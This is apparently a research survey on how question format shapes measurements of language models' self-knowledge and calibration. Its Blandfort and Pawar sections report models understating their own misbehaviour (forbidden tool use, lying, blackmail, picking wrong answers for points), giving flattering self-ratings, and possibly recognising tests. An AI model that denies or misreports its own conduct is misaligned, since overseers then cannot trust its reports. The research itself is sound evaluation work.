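Zeng and colleagues report skill relative to a simple baseline as well as raw scores, because a model whose answers change on only 5% of items could score 0.95 by always predicting "no change". For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the baseline is the score from always giving the most common correct answer. For numerical questions, it is the score from always giving the average of the measured values. For free text, they set the baseline at zero.

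They score a number as 1 minus the squared error. In one example, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code for a programming exercise was to call certain built-in functions. It answered 0.92, reasoning that max(), one of those functions, was the usual choice. Only one of its five sampled programs used any of them, a rate of 0.20, so the answer scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² = 0.48. An answer of 0.5 would have scored 0.91, though a model could give it without knowing anything about the item. Raw scores on number tasks can therefore look high when the model knows very little.

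Across 18 models, the best average skill was +0.147, from DeepSeek-V3.1. Size was a poor guide, as Qwen3-8B reached +0.108 and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B only +0.056. Zeng and colleagues give the skill on each task, before any extra training, for three smaller models:

| Question | Answer format | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this edit change your answer? | Yes/no | −0.11 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
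| Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | Multiple choice | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Which part of the prompt most affects your output? | Multiple choice | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | Number | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | Number | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| What confidence did you state in your answer? | Number | −0.26 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
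| How likely is this feature to appear in your output? | Number | −0.12 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| What will your output be? | Free text | +0.17 | +0.49 | +0.34 |
| Write an edit that would change your answer. | Free text | +0.49 | +0.57 | +0.57 |
| Average of all nine | | −0.01 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Average without free text | | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

The free-text scores can't be compared with the others because their baseline is zero, although they seem much better. Models can also do both free-text tasks with little self-knowledge. A model can predict its output by answering the prompt, which is the shortcut that Binder and colleagues avoided. It can change its answer to a mathematics problem by changing a number in it, which would change any competent model's answer. Zeng and colleagues ask for a minimal edit, but their score only measures whether the answer changed.

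Without the free-text tasks, all three models do worse on average than the simple rules. They may still know something about themselves, since response bias alone can make skill negative. The rules also use each model's measured averages, which the models were not given.

Models do slightly better with multiple choice than with numbers, but the scoring matters here too. By default, Zeng and colleagues test each of the three edits with a single run. When several edits tie, for instance because none of them changed the answer, they count any of the tied options as correct, so high raw scores are easy to get. In a separate test, six larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.92 on the three-edit question. The simple rule also benefits from ties, so skill is a fairer measure than the raw score.

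### The same question as a yes/no and as a number

One pair of tasks comes close to a real test of format. Zeng and colleagues ask a model whether an edit will change its answer, and also how likely the change is. In the 18-model comparison, they ran each prompt only once to limit the cost, so the measured rate of change is always 0 or 1. The two tasks therefore have the same correct answers.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had practically the same skill with yes/no answers as with numbers. GPT-OSS-20B scored +0.08 with yes/no and −0.05 with a number. This might suggest that it has information it can't express as a probability, but the two skill scores use different scales.

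The model in the earlier example refuses 20 of 100 requests and predicts its refusals with an accuracy of 0.88 and a skill of 0.08. If it expresses the same judgements as probabilities of 1 and 0, it still scores 0.88, but the rule it is compared with is now to say 0.20 every time, which scores 1 − (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.84. Its skill therefore halves to 0.04. It could raise this to 0.07 by stating its actual refusal rates, which are 0.67 where it expects a refusal and 0.05 where it doesn't. Even perfect predictions would have a skill of only 0.16 in the number format, compared with 0.20 for yes/no.

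The scale can't explain all of GPT-OSS-20B's drop, because the same yes/no judgements written as 0 and 1 would score 0.13 lower only if edits changed the model's answer on more than a third of items. The model might have chosen poor probabilities, or more of its replies might have been unreadable, and Zeng and colleagues count unreadable replies as complete failures. The prompts also differed slightly, because some yes/no questions showed the model its original answer and none of the number questions did.

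A single run also measures a rate only crudely, so even a perfect estimate of that rate can lose points. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of runs for Llama-3.1-8B and found that its average skill stayed within the margin of error, so the crude measurement probably matters more for particular items than for the overall result.

Another of their examples shows that a yes/no prediction can miss how often a model changes its answer. A mathematics problem implies that a man called Alex weighs 498 pounds, and the edit adds a note that his recorded weight is 497. All three models predicted that the note would not change their final answer. Over ten runs with the note, GPT-5.5 changed its answer nine times, Gemini 3.1 Pro ten times and Claude Opus 4.7 three times. Claude's prediction counts as correct because its most common answer stayed the same, but if the researchers had asked for a rate,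 "0%" would have been 30 percentage points too low.

Rewording the questions mattered less. On five tasks with six larger models, Zeng and colleagues tried a paraphrase, a plain-text reply instead of a structured one, and changes to the background information. The largest change in the average raw score was from 0.81 to 0.79. The largest drop on a single task was from 0.92 to 0.86, when they paraphrased the question about three edits. The scores are therefore fairly stable to wording, but none of these variants changed the answer type, so we can't infer from them what would happen if a choice became a number or free text.

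### Does training in one format carry over?

Zeng and colleagues also trained the three smaller models on each task separately, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The training items came from roughly 100 other datasets. If self-knowledge is a general ability that models express in different formats, training in one format should help in the others.

Training on one kind of question sometimes improved a model's predictions about itself on another. Training Llama-3.1-8B to state how likely an edit was to change its answer raised its skill on the yes/no version of that question from −0.11 to −0.06, and on predicting its own accuracy from −0.05 to +0.03. Llama's skill at picking the most disruptive edit, a multiple-choice task, rose from −0.06 to +0.07 when it trained on that task, and to +0.15 when it trained instead on another multiple-choice task, identifying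 the most influential part of a prompt. Other combinations lowered skill. For example, Llama was worse at predicting its accuracy after training on the yes/no question.

When a model is trained on one task and tested on another, a shared format seems to help a little in Llama and hardly at all in GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-8B. Averaged across the four number tasks, training Llama on one number task raised its skill on the other three by 0.07, while training it on a task in another format raised its skill on number tasks by 0.03. The gains were 0.05 and 0.04 for GPT-OSS-20B, and both were about zero for Qwen3-8B.

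Training on all the tasks together raised average skill to +0.09 for Llama, +0.12 for Qwen and +0.13 for GPT-OSS-20B. Without the two free-text tasks, though, each model's average is almost exactly 0, which means that on the other tasks training brought the models up to the level of the simple rules, on average, but not beyond it.

Some of the improvement also came from learning to produce a readable answer. At the start of training, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes reasoned until it ran out of space without answering. Zeng and colleagues separated the gain in raw score due to more readable replies from the gain due to better ones. Better replies accounted for 38% of the gain in GPT-OSS-20B, 45% in Llama and 88% in Qwen. So a format can make a model seem to lack self-knowledge when it is actually failing to finish its reply.

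The training method also mattered. Zeng and colleagues used supervised training, in which the model imitates sample answers, on the question of how likely an edit was to change the answer. Average skill fell from −0.01 to −0.07 in Llama and from +0.11 to −0.02 in Qwen, and Llama often produced gibberish when the other tasks called for a different kind of reply. Binder and colleagues also trained on example answers, and their models showed no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. The narrow training format might be part of the reason, but their experiment can't separate the effect of format from the effect of changing the subject.

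### Does the own-model advantage depend on format?

Zeng and colleagues tested for privileged access by asking models how likely an edit is to change the answer. They trained models on this question and had them predict both their own behaviour and another model's. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B each predicted itself better than the other model did. Skill at predicting Qwen was 0.129 for Qwen and 0.067 for GPT-OSS-20B, while skill at predicting GPT-OSS-20B was 0.125 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.085 for Qwen. But when they paired Qwen with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. Llama was much weaker before training, so this doesn't rule out some privileged access in Llama, but it does mean that general ability can outweigh it.

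*Would this change your answer?* describes a related experiment that used yes/no claims about how edits would change a model's behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to judge these claims about themselves and about each other. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa.

Free-text explanations gave the opposite result. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers had models explain their behaviour and gave the explanations to other models, which used them to predict what the first model would do. A model's own explanations improved these predictions more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Part of the advantage could come from a model seeing its own written reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3, which doesn't produce any.

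| Study | What the model reports | Own-model advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | Yes, after training |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether it would switch its answer | No |
| Song and colleagues | Which of two sentences or words is better or likelier | No |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Whether an edit would change its behaviour (yes/no) | No |
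| Zeng and colleagues | How likely an edit is to change its answer (number) | In one pair of models but not in another |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | An explanation in free text | Yes |

These results don't establish that free text brings out privileged access or that a forced choice suppresses it. The free-text result compares a model with models from other families, so Song and colleagues' objection applies: a closely related model might have written equally helpful explanations. Binder and colleagues found an advantage in yes/no questions about short answers but none in questions about switching answers, which suggests that the advantage depends on the behaviour being predicted rather than the format.

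The studies also disagree when the behaviour is similar. *Would this change your answer?* notes that Binder and colleagues found no own-model advantage for the influence of hints, while Li and colleagues (2026) did. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), an earlier study by Li and colleagues found that a model needs less training data to explain itself than to explain another model. Measuring the data needed might be a more sensitive test than measuring final accuracy, because two models can end up equally good even if one was better at the start.

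Models can sometimes describe themselves accurately in numbers too. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for the attributes of each option. When asked in a separate conversation how heavily they weighted each attribute, two trained models gave numbers that correlated with their actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the training could not guess the weights. The trained models may have been recalling something stored during training rather than observing their decisions, but either way they could express it as a number.

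### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to give the same models the same items in both forced-choice and free-text form and score both against the models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar compare paired choices with numbers, not free text, for the same behaviours.

The closest experiment, in *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (2025), tested whether a model knows that its answer is correct. It turned open questions into multiple-choice questions, using the model's own answers as the options. This may have improved the models' judgement of whether they knew the answer, but they got fewer questions right because similar wrong answers misled them. The new format had therefore changed the task as well as the self-report. With ordinary answer options, accuracy usually rises instead. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*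 (2025), models averaged 48% on multiple-choice questions and about 23% on short-answer questions.

Research on values and personality doesn't settle the question either. Didenko and colleagues report that forced choices change models' answers about values, but that studies disagree about the direction. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites studies in which replacing agreement ratings with choices between actions in a described situation narrowed the gap between self-report and behaviour but didn't close it. Mixtral-8×7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire and 5 out of 5 on a described situation. The situation also gave the model more detail than the questionnaire did, so the difference isn't purely due to format.

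A comparison would also have to keep the format of the behaviour fixed. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of a category, first in one word and then with no limit on length. Asked for a tree, the models chose "oak" in 94% of one-word replies and 95% of free ones. Asked for a painter, they chose Picasso in 59% of one-word replies, but their most common choice in free replies was Vincent van Gogh. A model that predicts "Picasso" could therefore be right about its one-word answer and wrong about its free one. If researchers changed the format of both the prediction and the behaviour, they couldn't tell whether the model's self-knowledge had changed or only what it had to predict.

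## Does forcing a choice reveal what a direct question hides?

A model that answers "0 out of 100" to every question about its own bad behaviour may have no idea when it behaves badly. It may also have some idea but answer 0 unless the evidence is very strong, so its answers don't show what it knows. A forced choice prevents this blanket denial by making the model pick, for example, which of two situations would more often lead it to lie.

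Blandfort and Pawar compared direct questions with forced choices on nine behaviours. The forced choices revealed more information, but most of it seems to concern AI models in general rather than the particular model that answered.

### Rates and comparisons for nine behaviours

Blandfort and Pawar measured how often twelve model configurations showed a behaviour in a range of situations, such as different exam subjects. Six were small and mid-sized models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4-nano. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off. The researchers then tried fifteen methods of predicting those rates. Some methods only describe the situation to the model. Others show it the exact test items or its own measured rates in other situations, and a few don't query the model.

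The researchers chose each method's settings using one part of the data and kept the rest for a single final test. Before running that test, they wrote down thirteen predictions. Nine held, one partly held and three failed. They treated a case as too noisy to score if its best possible correlation was below about 0.71.

The table shows the average correlation with the measured rates for two question formats. One asked for a rate out of 100. The other asked for many choices between two situations, which were combined into a ranking.

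| Behaviour | Rate, from description | Comparison, from description | Rate, with exact items | Comparison, with exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring some demographic groups | −0.11 | – | +0.26 | +0.12 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.21 | +0.06 | +0.32 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | +0.06 | +0.29 | +0.43 | +0.09 |
| Dropping a correct answer when a user objects | +0.03 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.32 |
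| Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| Breaking an airline's policy for a customer | +0.01 | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Handing a customer over to a human | +0.08 | +0.27 | +0.22 | +0.07 |
| Asserting something it doesn't believe | +0.08 | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.47 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.18 | +0.03 |
| All | +0.04 | +0.22 | +0.24 | +0.22 |

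From a description alone, comparisons average +0.22 and rates only +0.04. Comparisons have no score for demographic bias, because every question about that behaviour already compares two groups. Leaving demographic bias out would raise the average for rates only to about +0.06, so the missing score doesn't explain the gap. The gap was smaller on the tuning data, at +0.16 for comparisons and +0.08 for rates on seven of the behaviours.

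Blandfort and Pawar think comparisons do better because the model doesn't have to state an incriminating rate. The clearest case is the forbidden tool. When asked for a rate, every model gave the same denial in every situation, which counts as a correlation of 0, and their answers averaged 42 percentage points below the measured rates. Comparisons made the same models rank the situations, and the ranking correlated with their behaviour at +0.21.

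Denial can't be the whole explanation, because comparisons also raised the score for exam questions, from +0.06 to +0.29, and there is no reason to expect a model to deny that it answers correctly. Blandfort and Pawar mention that relative judgements may be easier, and this result supports that.

When the models saw the exact items, rates and comparisons scored almost the same on average, but only because large differences cancelled out. Comparisons were still far better for forbidden tools and for lying, which fits the idea that comparisons get around denial. Rates were far better for exam questions, possibly because the researchers averaged separate estimates for up to twenty items per subject, which gives a finer measure than a series of choices. The blackmail row does not fit the denial account well. Even with the full scenario in front of them, the models mostly answered 0% when asked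 for a rate, yet comparisons reached only +0.03.

Reasoning seems to help with comparisons more than with rates. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5's score on comparisons from a description rose from +0.12 to +0.39, while its score on direct rates rose from +0.03 to +0.12. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also did better on comparisons with reasoning on, although for these two models the set of behaviours scored differed slightly between settings. Results for a single model are uncertain because each behaviour had only 7 to 33 situations.

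A drawback of comparisons is that they don't show how often a behavior occurs. A model that lies in 1% of cases in one situation and 2% in another would give the same answer as a model that lies in 40% and 80%. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use needs to know which of these it is.

### Do the models hide what they know?

If a model has information about its own misbehaviour but doesn't report it when asked directly, a question that makes the admission deniable might elicit it. Survey researchers use list experiments to do this with people. One group sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many apply to them. Another group sees the same list with a sensitive behaviour added. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of the second group counted the sensitive behaviour, but nobody can tell which people did.

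Blandfort and Pawar tried this with the six smaller models on four behaviours, running it 100 times for each situation. The resulting rates had a correlation of 0.00 with the measured rates (95% interval −0.09 to +0.10). They ran this experiment only on the tuning data and did not test the larger models.

Other ways of making an admission easier each worked on one model at most. Promising anonymity changed nothing. Llama 4 Maverick stopped denying that it used forbidden tools when it was asked in slang and told that models use them all the time, and its answers then correlated with its behaviour at +0.47. The same prompt produced flat denial or noise in the other models tested.

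Giving more detail often made the denial stronger. When the researchers described the points test in general terms, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted on average that it would pick the overvalued answer 75% of the time. When they specified that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to 0%. These predictions evidently depend on how bad the behaviour sounds.

The failed list experiment makes hidden knowledge less likely but doesn't rule it out. A model can recognise the sensitive item and omit it from the count, just as it can from a direct answer. Blandfort and Pawar accept that their methods can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

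Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, got different answers from lists than from direct questions. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 four factual statements, two true and two false, and asked how many they agreed with. In other runs he added a fifth, such as "Torture can sometimes be justified." The claim about mass surveillance raised the count in all three models. Claude and Gemini also sometimes counted the claims about torture, discrimination and a first nuclear strike. When asked directly for a yes or no, Claude rejected all four claims, and the other two models accepted only the one about surveillance.

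As a check, Chupilkin added the false statement that the Sun rises in the west, and the count didn't change. This shows that a longer list doesn't raise the count by itself, but not that the models were hiding approval. When the statement about torture appears among statements about dolphins and the shape of the Earth, a model may treat "can sometimes be justified" as a weak factual claim and accept it more readily than if asked about torture directly. A debatable but harmless statement would have been a closer control.

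The experiments also measure different things. Chupilkin's measures attitudes, and there is no behaviour that could show whether the list or the direct answer is closer to the truth. Blandfort and Pawar found that lists don't predict where a model misbehaves.

### Is the recovered information about the model itself?

Blandfort and Pawar repeated their questions with "capable AI agents in general" in place of "you". When models had only a description to go on, the rates they gave for AI agents in general correlated with their own behaviour at +0.16, compared with +0.04 for the rates they gave for themselves and +0.22 for forced comparisons. Asking about AI agents in general therefore gives most of the benefit of forcing a choice.

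With the exact items, the general question scored +0.28 and the question about the model itself scored +0.24, a difference that could be due to chance. The average of other models' predictions about themselves scored +0.35, but this comparison is a little unfair because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors. In a fairer test, which used one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at +0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

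These controls with exact items used rates. Blandfort and Pawar did not run paired comparisons about AI agents in general, which would be the most direct way to show what the comparisons draw on. But for every method that involves questioning a model, they checked whether the model's answers fitted it better than they fitted other models, and found little or no advantage. So the comparisons probably rely on general knowledge as well.

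A model can only show knowledge specific to itself if it behaves differently from other models. To estimate how much there is to know, Blandfort and Pawar calculate

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 for exam questions, because the models find the same subjects hard, so a lack of self-knowledge there means little. It was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's policy, and the models still predicted themselves poorly.

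The results allow for a small amount of self-knowledge. After the researchers controlled for the other models' behaviour, a model's predictions with exact items still correlated with its own behaviour at +0.12. This correlation came mainly from demographic bias and from dropping correct answers. It might reflect self-knowledge, or the model might be inferring something from the items that the other models' average behaviour doesn't capture.

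They also trained four models to predict properties of their own replies, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reported rates and its behaviour only rose from +0.18 to +0.19. A model can therefore learn to predict its next answer without learning how often it does something across many situations.

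### The flattering shift

Models give different rates when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six behaviours where a high rate is clearly bad, they gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. The difference was 9 points when the models could see the exact items. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher.

The shift is the difference between a model's answer about itself and its answer about AI agents in general, and the answer about itself isn't always the less accurate one. When models were given a description and asked how often they would pick a wrong answer to earn points, their estimates were on average 2 percentage points too low for themselves and 31 too high for AI agents in general. For the use of forbidden tools, their estimates were 42 percentage points too low for themselves and 35 too low for AI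 agents in general.

To find out where the shift comes from, Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the final question. When the subject was "you", 72% of the answers were exactly 0, compared with 49% when it was an AI agent. They argue that "would you" invites a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about AI agents invites an estimate of frequency. If the difference between the two answers contained self-knowledge, it should predict where a model departs from the other models, but the correlation between the difference and those departures was −0.02.

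The researchers list several limits. The nine tests are public, and reasoning was tried only at a low setting. Some of the safest models never misbehaved in a given test, which left no variation to predict. Those models may also have recognised that they were being tested, which the study can't detect. In the tests with long tool-using conversations, the "exact items" show only how the conversation starts, so poor predictions there may reflect how hard it is to forecast a long interaction. The estimate of how much is model-specific depends on which other models are in the group. The researchers analysed the flattering shift in this form only after seeing the test results, so the analysis describes those results rather than confirming a prediction.

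### How a forced choice can create a preference

A forced choice yields an answer even when the model has no preference to report. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* by having models play a user with known preferences. In one example, the prompt describes someone as liking or disliking risk and having no preference about colour intensity. The model must then choose between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one.

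A user can choose one colour more often than the other and still count as neutral, but the choice shouldn't depend on whether the user likes risk. It often did. Across 477 test cases, changing the user's main trait moved the probability of an unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference about the unrelated choice, this happened in at most 3.6% of cases.

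When asked directly about the preference, the models correctly reported that the user had none, but the forced choice produced a direction that nobody had specified. This can distort other results too. In simulated investment decisions, adding irrelevant colour labels to the brochures changed the measured effect of a user's attitude to risk by 25.5 percentage points.

These choices were not random. The unrelated choice shifted both with and without the statement of neutrality in 1,240 cases, and in 1,237 of them it shifted in the same direction both times. So a forced choice can be very consistent without reflecting a preference that the model would report.

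Consistent answers to forced choices don't show whether a model will act on them, so studies that take consistency as evidence need to test behaviour separately. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. They fitted one ranking to each model's choices in each area, and these rankings predicted 94% of further choices correctly. But the paper also reports a gap between the rankings and the models' behaviour.

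### Allowing "equal" and "it depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models may decline to choose. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority, for every pair of 16 values. The answers were the models' stated preferences. The researchers inferred the models' revealed preferences from the actions they chose in 3,000 moral dilemmas, where each action served some values at the expense of others. "Revealed" here means that a model chose an action in a written scenario, not that it carried the action out.

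They ranked the 16 values by each method and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. When models had to choose in both parts, the correlation varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. When models could also answer "equal" or "it depends" about the abstract values, but still had to choose in the dilemmas, Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could decline to choose in both parts, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

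The score can rise without any change in what a model knows about itself. Suppose a model has firm priorities for 40 of the 120 pairs of values and follows them in the dilemmas, while its answers for the other 80 depend on the wording. If it must always choose, two thirds of its stated ranking is noise. If it may decline those 80, the ranking includes only the firm pairs, and the score goes up as an exam mark would if students could skip every question they were unsure of.

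Between 48% and 100% of the models' answers about abstract values were neutral. A correlation of 0.7 therefore means that a model's forced choices tend to match the priorities it states when it can stay neutral, which may cover less than half of the pairs. Differences in wording may also have affected the results. The forced version reproduced an earlier test with questions such as which value is "more important to uphold", while the new version asked what should happen when two values conflict.

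The correlation collapses when neutrality is allowed in the dilemmas because too few decisions remain. If a model stays neutral in 95% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 choices are left to rank 16 values. Some models were neutral about that often or more, including versions of Mistral-3-8B, which were neutral in nearly all dilemmas. The low correlation doesn't show that these models act against their stated values, because the test records so few of their choices.

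Discarding neutral answers also changes the ranking. Mahajan and colleagues rank stated values by their share of wins among decisive answers. Suppose a model compares truthfulness with 15 other values and chooses truthfulness 13 times and the other value twice, so truthfulness has a win rate of 87%. If the model chooses privacy once and answers "it depends" the other 14 times, privacy wins 1 out of 1, or 100%, and ranks above truthfulness. Counting each neutral answer as half a win would give privacy (1 + 7) / 15 = 53%, well below truthfulness. Mahajan and colleagues drop neutral answers because keeping them creates many ties, but they conclude that future measures should model neutrality.

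Allowing neutral answers can also change conclusions about which models are more consistent. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had a higher correlation between stated and revealed values only when neutral answers were allowed in the stated part alone. The rank correlation between capability and this consistency was 0.58 in that case, −0.2 when both parts forced a choice, and −0.04 when neither did.

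Models don't always use a neutral option properly. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models selection problems with a "none of the above" option. No model chose it when a valid answer existed. When there was no valid answer, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B chose it in 56% to 61% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3%. Models can overuse a neutral option in one test and underuse it in another, so how often they choose it is also subject to response bias.

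### Forced choices in personality questionnaires

Personality questionnaires usually ask people to rate how well a statement describes them, for example from 1 to 7. This is called a Likert scale, and it lets respondents agree with everything flattering. Psychologists therefore sometimes use forced choices between statements that sound equally good. The idea is easy to express in numbers. If a wish to look good adds the same amount b to the appeal of two statements with appeal u₁ and u₂, the difference stays the same:

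(u₁ + b) − (u₂ + b) = u₁ − u₂

Blandfort and Pawar's paired comparisons have a similar advantage because both situations involve the same bad behaviour. The bias no longer cancels out if one statement sounds better than the other.

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same 120 statements in both formats. In the forced-choice version, a model ranked three statements at a time from most to least like itself. The three statements measured different personality traits and had similar ratings for social desirability.

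Both formats gave the models high scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness and lower ones for neuroticism and extraversion. The forced choices separated the traits more clearly, and extraversion came out much lower. Li and colleagues consider this more realistic, because a language model has no need for parties or friends. But they didn't compare the scores with any behaviour, and the scoring method could also explain the low extraversion. In a ranking, a statement about extraversion can only move up if another statement moves down, so very high conscientiousness can lower the extraversion score by itself.

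They also report that forced choices were more consistent in five of the six models. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.92 on forced choices and 0.73 on the Likert scale. But the two scores are calculated differently. For forced choices, the researchers checked whether the ranking stayed the same when they reordered the statements, and a model that ranked at random would score about 0.66. For the Likert scale, they compared positively and negatively worded statements about the same trait, and a model that answered 4 every time would score a perfect 1. Comparing the scores therefore can't show that one format is more reliable.

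Another limit is that some statements, such as "insult people", trigger refusals learned in safety training. Li and colleagues repeated the forced question until the model gave a valid ranking, which they acknowledge may make the answers less authentic.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, directly tested whether question format affects how flattering a model's answers are. They had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 invented people with preset personalities. Each model answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The models either rated 60 statements one at a time or saw the same statements in 30 pairs, closely matched for desirability, and rated how much better one statement in each pair fitted than the other.

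Okada and colleagues estimated the traits with a statistical model of the differences between statements, so that a gain in one trait would not be treated as a loss in another. The instruction to impress shifted the scores significantly in all 45 combinations of model and trait on the Likert scale, compared with 4 with matched pairs.

The matched pairs were somewhat worse than the Likert scale at recovering the personalities that the researchers had assigned, although most correlations stayed above 0.5. Part of this loss may be because the matched pairs gave 30 answers and the Likert scale gave 60. The experiment shows that matched pairs limit how much a model can improve its image on request. The researchers could check accuracy because they had written each personality into the prompt. A model describing itself has no such profile to copy, so the accuracy of either format still has to be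 checked against its behaviour.

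## Why does a multiple-choice question make a model look better at knowing what it knows?

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of questions and guesses the rest. In free text its guesses are almost never right, so it scores 40%. With four options, a quarter of its guesses are right, and it scores

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55

If the model states 50% confidence on every question, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points in free text and underconfident by 5 with options, even though neither its knowledge nor its confidence has changed.

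Guessing has the opposite effect on discrimination. Suppose the model can tell exactly when it is guessing, and states high confidence when it knows the answer and low confidence when it doesn't. In free text, every high-confidence answer is right and every low-confidence answer is wrong, so its AUROC is a perfect 1. With options, 15 of its 60 guesses are right by luck, and they have the same low confidence as the 45 wrong ones:

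AUROC = (40 × 45 + ½ × 15 × 45) / (55 × 45) = 0.86

So the same multiple-choice test can make an overconfident model look well calibrated and make perfect self-knowledge look imperfect.

### What happens when a researcher adds options

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave six models the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, once without options and once with a choice between the right answer and three wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows four of the models. Its guessing column gives the score each model would have reached if the options had helped only through lucky guesses.

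| Model | Accuracy, free text | Free text plus guessing | Accuracy, four options | ECE, free text | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 51% | 73% | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 40% | 65% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 31% | 47% | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 29% | 44% | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Accuracy rose by more than guessing can explain. The models may also have recognised answers they couldn't recall, and some wrong options may have been too easy to rule out.

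Chhikara concludes that options improve the alignment between confidence and accuracy. The figures suggest that this happened mainly because accuracy rose, while confidence barely changed. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives its average confidence. That sum is roughly 80–86% in free text and 77–82% with options. GPT-4o looks very well calibrated with four options largely because its usual confidence happens to be close to its 73% accuracy on that test.

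In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested small models on facts such as where a person died, and found that calibration improved as they added options. Lucky guesses can't explain this, since they become rarer with more options. But Kissling and colleagues computed confidence by scaling the probabilities of the competing statements to add up to 1, so each extra option takes some probability away from the favourite, which helps an overconfident model. This scaling doesn't apply to confidence that a model states in words.

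The effect of the format also depends on what the confidence is about. *CritiCal* (2025) compared five models' confidence in a particular answer with their uncertainty about the question as a whole. Confidence in the answer was better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while uncertainty about the question was better calibrated on open-ended ones. A researcher who asks only for confidence in the answer could therefore exaggerate the advantage of multiple choice.

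### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues provided much of the early evidence that language models can judge their own knowledge. They tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards. On multiple-choice questions, they used the probability a model gave each option's letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and a few worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further.

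The lettered options gave these probabilities a clear meaning. In free text, a model that is sure of the first US president may divide its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions, so no single wording gets a high probability. With lettered options, all of that probability goes to the letter for Washington.

But choosing among options only requires a model to compare them. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the models could judge each option on its own by replacing the last one with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell considerably on MMLU. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't fix this. The earlier good calibration had therefore depended on the right answer being among the options.

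Judging one answer at a time worked better. The researchers showed the models a question with a single proposed answer and asked whether that answer was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on these questions, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

This suggested a way to measure a model's confidence in its free-text answers. The model answers an open question. The researchers then show it the answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability it assigns to "True", which they call P(True). Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general.

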